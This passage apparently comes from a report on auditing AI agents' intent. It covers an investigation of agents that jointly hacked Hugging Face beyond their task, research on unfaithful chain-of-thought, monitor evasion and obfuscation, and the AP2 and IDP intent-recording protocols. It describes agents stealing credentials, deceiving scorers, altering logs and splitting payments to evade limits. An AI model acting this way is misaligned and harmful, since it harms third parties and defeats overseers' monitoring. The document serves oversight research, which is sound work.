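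Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full chains of thought. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so that sample alone would have made attacking look more typical of the agents than it was. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board.

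Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They found it unreliable. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Since GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

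The records were also incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although all the changes the researchers found were small, obvious tests.

OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, so the report paraphrases the others. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, which might have helped explain the agents' behaviour. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text points out.

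### Knowledge

The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is much stronger than in the Kimi case. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. They found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

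A few agents acted on such concerns. One called the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. These cases show that at least some agents could recognise a limit and keep to it.

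A scan of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered reporting what was happening to a human, and none that tried. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, but they didn't look for one. Others raised the problem on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

By the definition used in model forensics, this was misalignment rather than a mistake, at least for the agents that wrote that they were out of scope. The samples are too small to show that all 700 agents knew they were out of scope. The conclusion that these agents were misaligned depends less on interpretation than many claims about intent do, because the instructions set a limit and these agents restated it before crossing it.

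### Coordination

The agents carried out the attack together, sharing stolen credentials, dividing up the work and giving one another assignments. One agent sent hundreds of assignments for the group's projects, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also made rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, but didn't always follow them. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

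The agents may still have had different reasons for taking part. An agent that carries out an assignment may share the aim behind it, or may just be treating the message as an instruction. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which could explain some of this behaviour. That training was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

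Some agents also took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that others would learn something. One wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A desire to raise its own score can't fully explain that choice. But several of these agents believed they could no longer pass, which would have made the sacrifice small.

Wijk and colleagues could usually tell which agent had done what. They tried to find the action that had produced each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and from this estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An investigator can therefore attribute a message to a particular run with some confidence, even when it is unclear whether the agent in that run was pursuing its own aim or another agent's.

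### Motive

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the software that would score the test, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
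| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to act mainly to learn about the scoring software, and about 30 to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, but hoped to find something useful.

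The messages provide some independent support. For about a day and a half before the attack, most of the agents' activity on the board was about how to make a false solution look genuine to the scorer. They already knew how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They wanted to fool that check and rarely wrote about hiding their actions from people.

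They were wrong about the check. OpenAI wasn't running one, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Their motive makes sense only given this false belief.

The false belief also suggests a counterfactual test. If the agents had known the scorer checked only the flag, most would presumably have had no reason to attack Hugging Face. Any that attacked anyway must have had some other aim, such as gaining access for its own sake or helping the group. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

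## Can an agent's stated reasons or internal states show its intent?

Wijk and colleagues had to infer the Hugging Face agents' motives mainly from what the agents had written, and auditors will often have to do the same. An agent's stated reasons are evidence of its intent, but auditors need to know the ways in which such statements can be wrong.

### How a stated reason can fail

Suppose the refund agent pays a $300 claim and writes that the payment history shows a duplicate charge. It may have omitted the real cause, for instance if it checked the history but paid because the customer threatened to post a bad review. It may have rationalised, if it decided to pay because of the threat and then searched the history for a justification. Or it may have misled on purpose, if it recognised that the charges were for separate orders but wrote otherwise to get the payment through.

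The log would contain the same sentence in all three cases, so the auditor needs other evidence. Rerunning the case without the threat would show whether the threat mattered. Making the agent answer without reasoning would show whether it could have settled on paying before reasoning. Deliberate deceit is the hardest to establish, since she would need signs that the agent had the correct information and that it gave the false reason because of the effect on the reader.

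OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case that may qualify. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When questioned afterward, it sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction. It falsified nothing in 20,000 runs whose prompts explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 falsified runs, so the falsification seems to have depended on the consequences Astra expected.

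### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why someone would make it, rather than by observing what caused it.

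In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call missing such a swap "choice blindness" and giving a sincere but invented explanation "confabulation".

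Language models learn from a great deal of human explanation, so they should be very good at producing plausible theories of why someone would act. But a model's chain of thought has one advantage over the shoppers' answers, because the model writes it before acting and the text is then part of the model's input, so it can help cause the action.

### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

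A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the causes of the model's answer. Researchers cannot observe those causes directly, so they test faithfulness by introducing a known one. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one option. If the hint makes the model switch to that option, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used a hint that a model could easily leave out of its explanation. Their prompt began with easy questions that had a black square beside each correct answer. The real question had a square beside one option, which might be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched to the marked option, it acknowledged the square 3% of the time, the best result among models not trained to reason at length. The reasoning models did better, but even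 the best of them usually left the square out. One from the Qwen family acknowledged it 17% of the time, DeepSeek R1 25% and a Gemini model 35%.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that reliably reports one kind of influence may therefore fail to report another.

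*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted notes into models' own reasoning, such as one saying to avoid mentioning Lincoln. Without such a note, DeepSeek R1 gave the expected answer 99.7% of the time. That fell to 43.6% when the note gave a plausible reason for avoiding the answer and 26.4% when the reason was extreme, so the written reasoning did affect the answers. But R1 disclosed the influence in only 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 14.2% and 1.0%. An auditor should therefore keep the chain of thought itself, since an agent's later account of it may leave out the passage that influenced its answer. The auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the transcript.

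### Predicting behaviour without knowing its cause

An operator who can spot an agent's bad actions in time may not need to know why the agent acts. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how accurately a monitor (a person or another model) can predict a specified property of the agent's actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* how a monitor can succeed when nobody has established that the agent's reasoning is faithful.

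Li and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model factual questions and added that an expert endorsed a wrong option. In one case, the model correctly answered that a passage by Pope Urban II was about pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when told that a "Stanford professor" favoured that answer. They then gave a monitor the question, the chain of thought, the final answer and the correct answer, and it correctly classified all 22 test cases as changed or unchanged. However, a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the monitor may not have needed the reasoning. About 73% of the chains of thought in the selected cases mentioned the expert, but the researchers could not establish that these mentions matched how the endorsement affected the model internally.

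The refund firm could be in the same position. Suppose the agent pays false claims to close complaints, and the most persistent complainers also tend to be angry. A monitor that flags every chain of thought mentioning an angry customer might catch most of the false payments. The firm could hold those payments for review, but the auditor would be wrong to report that the agent pays out of sympathy.

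Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express what a monitor needs in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, the condition is

I(Z; O | X) > 0

In words, the chain of thought must contain information about the output that the prompt doesn't. Mutual information measures association, which can arise without the stated reasons causing the output. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that monitoring works, because the monitor may fail to use the information.

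That happened in Li and colleagues' other experiment, in which the DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in code. They identified a pattern in its internal activity associated with reporting a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the content of the reasoning was connected to the verdict, and they don't claim it proves the reasoning was faithful. A jury of three other models then graded the analyses, using the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Its grades were right 42% of the time, while grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Someone who blamed such a failure on unfaithful reasoning might spend a lot of effort on the wrong component.

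### When the model cannot answer without reasoning

Emmons and colleagues proposed a reassuring explanation for the planted-hint results. Multiple-choice questions are often easy enough for the model to answer at once, so it can use the chain of thought to rationalise its answer. When a task is too hard to answer at once, they argued, the model has to reason in the text, where a monitor can see it.

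Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on difficult tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts about a patient. They removed one fact at a time, sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with and without it, and calculated

minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) / rate with the fact

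The rate here is how often the model gives the correct diagnosis. The formula also applies to refunds. If an agent pays 40% of doubtful claims when it can see how old the complaint is, and 30% when it can't, the complaint's age influenced at least (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 25% of the payments. If the agent's reasoning presents age as a factor in only 5% of the payments, its monitorability score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2, which is a failure because it is below 1.

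To rule out rationalisation, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and a clinical attribute labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either as a factor.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned without considering a fact such as the patient's sex and took it into account only at the very end. They took chains of thought written without the fact, added the fact to the prompt, and made the model answer at the point where it had settled on a diagnosis. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine attribute. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, even though the text did not mention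 the fact as a factor.

The tasks were harmless and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. A model could also pass by listing every fact as influential. Emmons and colleagues may still be right about more demanding cases. Bürger and colleagues expect a behaviour to become visible if it requires many consecutive reasoning steps devoted to it. A complicated fraud would probably show in the refund agent's chain of thought, while a slight bias towards customers who complain loudly might not.

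### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra includes fewer incriminating details in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. It sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

In tests without such instructions, most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. The gap remained in two sets of tests because a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while the chain of thought gave an "independent-looking rationale". In one of these sets, which used health questions where the patient expressed an opinion, Astra's chains of thought were less revealing than Sol's, but its final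 answers acknowledged the opinion more often. A monitor that read only the chains of thought would have missed those acknowledgments.

OpenAI points out that the evasion results come largely from tests that told the model to evade, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. These findings are reassuring, but Apollo found that Astra wrote about being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, so it doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way. OpenAI says that similar declines in future models would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

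### Should developers train the chain of thought?

A developer could reward a model for reasoning that looks honest or penalise it for reasoning that looks suspicious, but the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer writing about its misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model went on cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. The risk of hiding misbehaviour without fixing it is the main argument for keeping chains of thought out of training rewards.

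A developer that avoids training the model's reasoning gives up a direct way to correct it when it is wrong, wasteful or offensive, even where correcting it would improve the model's behaviour. The reasoning may also be unfit to show to users, so the company may release only a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can remove hesitation and changes of mind, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An outside auditor who sees only the summary would then have weaker evidence than the developer.

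Keeping rewards away from a model's chain of thought does not guarantee that its reasoning will be readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's chains of thought, yet Astra's control over them grew during reinforcement learning, and the company is still investigating why. The precaution avoids one known way of spoiling the evidence, but there are evidently others.

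### Reading goals and plans from activations

Researchers can also look for intent in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought, and after the reasoning they did better. Activations can therefore contain information that the text leaves out.

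*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's behaviour with information decoded from its activations. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, moved one square at a time towards a goal through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. It could see the whole grid, so the researchers could calculate the best moves.

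The agent mostly behaved as one would expect if it were trying to reach the goal. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the agent had learned from games that keys matter. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that it also had the goal of collecting keys.

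| What the probes decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| The next move (chance is 25%) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Before the agent reasoned, its activations contained a rough map, from which the probe usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. After it reasoned, the map was harder to decode and the next move was easier to decode. Longer plans were only weakly decodable. The best probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

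The decoded maps help show whether a bad move was a mistake. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the case because there are only four possible moves, so a wrong one will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by luck. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5% averaged over grid sizes.

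A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the agent's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the move. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had decoded the map, didn't change the moves. Since replacing every layer at the grid text is close to showing the agent a different grid, these preliminary tests don't establish that the decoded map guides the agent.

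Other experiments have made that link. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it represented a possible rhyme, such as "rabbit", before starting the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. Decoding a plan and changing the behaviour by altering it is about as close as anyone has come to inspecting a language model's intentions directly, as one can in a BDI program.

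However, an agent's aim is much harder to find than a rhyme. Arghal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew where the goal was in every grid. To train a probe to detect the aim of closing complaints, the auditor would need many examples in which she already knew the agent had that aim.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

If a model had reliable access to its own states, an auditor could ask it what it intended. Binder and colleagues tested for such access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on information the examples didn't contain. The advantage held only on simple tasks.

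For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It did so before the concept had appeared in its output, so the answer couldn't have come from reading its own text. It almost never reported an injected thought when nothing had been injected.

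In another experiment, which resembles the one with the swapped photographs, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations from before the word appeared, it more often answered that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answers therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on the text. But it had not chosen the word, and an auditor who had only its answer would have believed that it had.

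## How can intent be recorded before an action is carried out?

An explanation that an agent gives after acting may be an invention, as when the model said it had meant to write "bread". An explanation recorded before the agent acts can't have been written to fit the outcome. An auditor examining a refund would want two records made beforehand: a mandate, in which the firm tells the agent what it may do, and a declaration, in which the agent tells the action gate what it is about to do and why. The auditor would want both because a mandate issued in January can't explain why the agent paid a particular customer in June, and the agent can't give itself authority by making a declaration.

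### A purchase made while the user is away

According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent buys something instead, the merchant can't tell whether the user authorized the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google announced in September 2025, replaces the click with mandates that other companies' software can check.

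The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate lists the user's conditions before anyone knows the final basket, while a closed mandate authorises one finished basket or one exact payment. A user who is present approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves the open ones, and the agent later signs closed ones that must meet her conditions.

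Recording intent before an action relies on two cryptographic tools, digital signatures and hashes. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key produced it and that the document hasn't changed since. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the hash, so including one document's hash in another links the second to that exact version of the first.

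The documentation's sample purchase is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, for $199. Suppose the user is willing to pay up to $200 but has a meeting at noon, when the sneakers go on sale.

1. The agent drafts the open mandates. The checkout mandate specifies one pair of these shoes and a permitted merchant. The payment mandate specifies her card and the $200 limit.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved, shows her the terms. She confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and an expiry time, which is one hour later in the sample. She then goes to her meeting.
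3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the item and its price, $199.
4. The agent writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key. Both contain the hash of the merchant's checkout, and further hashes tie them to the open mandates.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. It checks the $199 against the $200 limit and issues a payment token for this purchase.
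6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks the basket against her conditions and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that checkout.
7. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts, each with the hash of the mandate it answers.

An investigator can later follow the hashes from the receipt back to the $200 limit. If anyone had changed the price or the item along the way, a hash would no longer match.

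AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so ordinary code must perform every check. Suppose a malicious web page persuades the agent to buy a $900 watch. The credential provider would refuse because the price is over the limit, even if the merchant had helped deceive the agent.

At least one rule still depends on the agent's compliance. The agent must not present an open mandate a second time unless it has received a rejection for the first attempt, because it could otherwise buy two pairs of shoes. An agent that broke this rule might succeed in buying twice unless the credential provider kept its own record of the open mandates it had already honoured. Under AP2, such tracking is expected for mandates that allow repeat purchases.

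### Showing each company only what it needs

If every company could read the whole mandate, a merchant could see that the user's limit was $200 and would have little reason to charge her $180. AP2 addresses this with selective disclosure. The signed mandate contains hashes of certain details instead of the details themselves, and the agent reveals to each company only the details it needs. For example, if the user permits ten merchants, the agent can show the merchant it buys from that merchant's name and keep the other nine hidden. The merchant hashes its name together with a random string that the agent also supplies, and checks that the result appears in the signed mandate.

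The payment companies likewise receive the hash of the checkout, which doesn't reveal what is in the basket. Someone could try to identify the basket by hashing every likely one in advance. To prevent this, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature method that produces a different signature each time, so that identical baskets have different hashes.

The separation depends on a different company doing each job. AP2 lets a merchant act as its own payment processor, and such a merchant might see the limit.

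### What a signed mandate proves

AP2 is meant to provide "non-repudiable proof of intent" from the user. Its signatures show which terms someone signed and whether the purchase met them. But the agent drafts those terms from the user's request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the agent picks the wrong model of shoe, the only safeguard is that it must restate its understanding of the task and get the user's approval. If the user taps "confirm" without reading, she has signed a mandate for shoes she doesn't want. This is the gap between a stated goal and a true one described in the first section.

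Who signs also matters. AP2 permits the agent's provider to sign with its own key on the user's behalf, and the sample mandate carries a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1". That signature shows that the provider vouched for the user's approval. It would help in a dispute between the merchant and the user's bank, but much less if the user claims that the provider made up her approval.

The mandates also don't record why the agent chose one permitted purchase over another. Suppose the user permits ten merchants and the agent always buys from the one that pays its developer a commission. Every signature would be valid and every condition would be met. To test whether the commission influenced the agent's choice, the auditor would have to vary it and see whether the choice changed.

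Mastercard developed a related system with Google called Verifiable Intent. Despite its name, it records the user's mandate, not the agent's operative intention. It ties the user to a cryptographic key, states the limits of what she delegated, and gives the merchant and the card issuer different views of that statement, so they can check her approval without relying on another company's private logs. It can also work without AP2. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The two overlap more than this description suggests, because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence with selective disclosure.

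Google and Mastercard have contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance, which was still working towards common standards as of May 2026. AP2's developers expect that work to continue in the alliance's working groups on payments and on authentication for agents. The AP2 specification does not yet cover how long companies must keep the mandates, how an investigator obtains them or how to use them to resolve a dispute.

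### What the agent declares

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that an agent send the gate a declaration of its intent with every action it requests. Tom Sato, who works at the Japanese company MyAuberge, wrote it as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. The latest version is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December.

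Sato argues that existing standards cover what an agent may do, but none records what the agent believes it is doing when it acts. His declaration has more than a dozen fields, most of them identifiers. The table shows the main fields for the $620 refund from the first section. The firm owes the customer this refund, but it exceeds the agent's $500 limit.

| Field | Content for the refund |
|---|---|
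| Mandate | The identifier of the authorisation that the agent is using |
| Requested action | Pay a refund |
| Declared goal | "Return an overcharge" (up to 500 characters) |
| Reasoning basis | A type from a fixed list, with an explanation of up to 1,000 characters |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 for how sure the agent is that the action is appropriate |
| Need for human judgement | None, recommended or required |
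| Related events | Identifiers of earlier log entries that the agent considers relevant |
| Step and time | The action's place in the session, and when the agent wrote the declaration |

The previous version, of 10 June, explains the six types of reasoning basis more fully. In the refund agent's work, they might look like this:

- **Rule:** the policy says to repay confirmed duplicates, and this is a confirmed duplicate.
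- **Inference:** no rule covers the case, but the agent judges from the complaint and the history that the firm owes the money.
- **Instruction:** a manager, or another agent with more authority, told it to pay.
- **Reducing uncertainty:** the agent opens the payment history to find out whether the claim is valid.
- **Mission stage:** the agent marks the morning's queue as finished so that the next stage of a larger task can begin.
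- **Retry:** the gate refused an earlier attempt, and the agent states what has changed since.

Some declared reasons are much easier to check than others. An agent that declares an instruction has to identify the source, so the auditor can look for the manager's message. An agent that declares a retry has to cite the earlier attempt, which is in the log. But if the agent declares an inference, there may be nothing to look up. Even a genuine instruction may not be the reason the agent acted, since the agent might have paid anyway. Sato's list of the gate's checks on arrival also doesn't include confirming that the instruction exists, so a false citation could go unnoticed until an audit.

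### A refund refused and then approved

The gate first checks that the declaration is complete and matches the mandate. It then signs the declaration and adds it to a log before applying its rules to the request. Next it records the refusal or the completed action, followed by a short summary of the result. If the action went ahead, the gate then compares it with what the agent declared. Refused declarations stay in the log.

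Sato's version of 10 June includes a nine-entry log of a payment that the gate refuses at first and a person then approves. Adapted to the $620 refund, it looks like this:

| Entry | Step | What the gate records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Declaration: pay $620. Basis: inference. Human judgement: none needed. |
| 2 | 1 | Refusal: the firm's policy doesn't allow this payment. |
| 3 | 1 | Result: denied. |
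| 4 | 2 | Declaration: pay $620. Basis: retry, citing entry 1. "The amount exceeds my limit. Requesting approval." Human judgement: required. |
| 5 | 2 | Result: waiting for a person. |
| 6 | 3 | Declaration: pay $620. Basis: instruction, citing the manager's approval. |
| 7 | 3 | Action completed: the refund changes from "pending" to "paid". |
| 8 | 3 | Result: permitted. |
| 9 | 3 | Check: the completed action matches the declaration. |

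The manager's decision is kept outside the nine entries, in a separate record of the approval process that entries 5 and 6 refer to. An auditor asking who authorised the $620 needs that record more than any of the agent's own statements, so the firm has to keep it as well as the nine entries.

The refused attempt is also useful evidence. Suppose the agent had responded to the refusal by paying the customer $480 and then $140, each within its limit. The two declarations might look harmless by themselves, but coming seconds after a refused $620 payment, they would suggest that the agent was evading the limit.

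In the check in entry 9, the gate compares only the name of the requested action with the name of the completed action, character by character. It doesn't check the declared goal or reason. If the agent declares that it will "pay a refund" to correct a duplicate charge and then pays a claim it knows to be false, the check reports a match. A mismatch is more likely to reveal a software fault, since the agent sends the declaration and the request together and both have to contain the same action name. Sato lists three possible causes of a mismatch, which the check can't distinguish: a programming error, an agent that an attacker took over after it submitted the declaration, and an agent that exploited the delay before the action.

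Sato's June revision also softened the response to a mismatch, requiring a warning instead of stopping the session until a person had dealt with it.

### Can anyone make up the reason later?

Sato claims that if a system follows his specification, committing the declaration of intent before the action makes it "structurally impossible" to fabricate an intent later. Whether this is true depends on who could alter the log and what counts as fabrication.

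The log is meant to be append-only, so the gate can add entries but nobody can change or remove them, and tamper-evident, so any alteration would show. The signature on each entry exposes changes to it, because altered text would no longer match the signature. Deletion is harder to detect. Removing an entry from the middle leaves a gap in the step numbers, but removing the last few does not. A common remedy is to include the previous entry's hash in each entry and regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. If someone then changed or removed entries covered by that hash, the log would no longer match the outsider's copy.

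Signatures also don't stop whoever controls the signing key from backdating a declaration. Sato defines three levels of protection, all of which comply with the specification. At the first, the gate can be a library inside the agent's own application, and the application can manage the key, so whoever controls the application could sign a new declaration with yesterday's date. He describes the protection against suppressed records at this level as "probabilistic", which is hard to reconcile with "impossible". At the second level, the gate runs as a separate process and the agent can't reach the key, though the gate's operator may still be able to. At the third, secure hardware allows only verified software to use the key.

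The second level is probably enough for an auditor who suspects the agent, but an auditor who suspects the operator needs the third level or a copy of the log outside the operator's control. The 10 June version required operators at the second and third levels to register their session records with an outside transparency service. In the 30 June version, Sato lists outside registration only as a recommendation for the first level.

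Even a perfect log can't rule out rationalisation, because an agent can make up a reason before it acts. If the refund agent submits a rationalisation with its request, the gate will preserve it. The log then shows that the agent gave this reason before the gate ruled on the request, but not that the reason came before the agent's choice or influenced it.

If the log is sound, nobody can deny that the agent stated its intent, but an auditor can still rerun the case and find evidence that the statement was false. Sato's claim that "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not" therefore applies only to whether the agent made the statement. Later in the draft, under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof", Sato accepts that the statement may be false and notes that a compromised or hostile agent may misdescribe its reasoning. The experiments on stated reasons in the last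 section suggest that an honest agent may do so too.

A fixed record makes a false reason more useful to the auditor because it gives her one specific claim to test. Without the record, an operator could offer a new explanation whenever the old one failed.

### How confident is the agent, and who checks?

Sato's declaration also includes the agent's own estimate of its confidence. The gate can't verify this estimate when it arrives, but its rules may depend on it. In one example from the 10 June version, an agent may close a booking without human help only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. This gives an agent trying to close bookings a reason to declare 0.8 even if it is less confident.

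The latest version of Sato's design could even lead an agent to overstate its confidence. When the gate refuses an action, it must report which fields of the agent's declaration would have to change for approval. In Sato's example, this guidance includes a required confidence of 0.75 or above. An agent that had declared 0.6 could try again with 0.75 without having learned anything new about the case. Sato also forbids gates to reveal thresholds that would help an agent get around the rules, but his example seems to reveal one.

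The safeguard against inflated confidence is a warning that the gate issues when an agent's high confidence and its results don't fit. Over at least ten declarations, the gate calculates

warning ratio = (requests refused or sent to a person) / (declarations with confidence of 0.8 or more)

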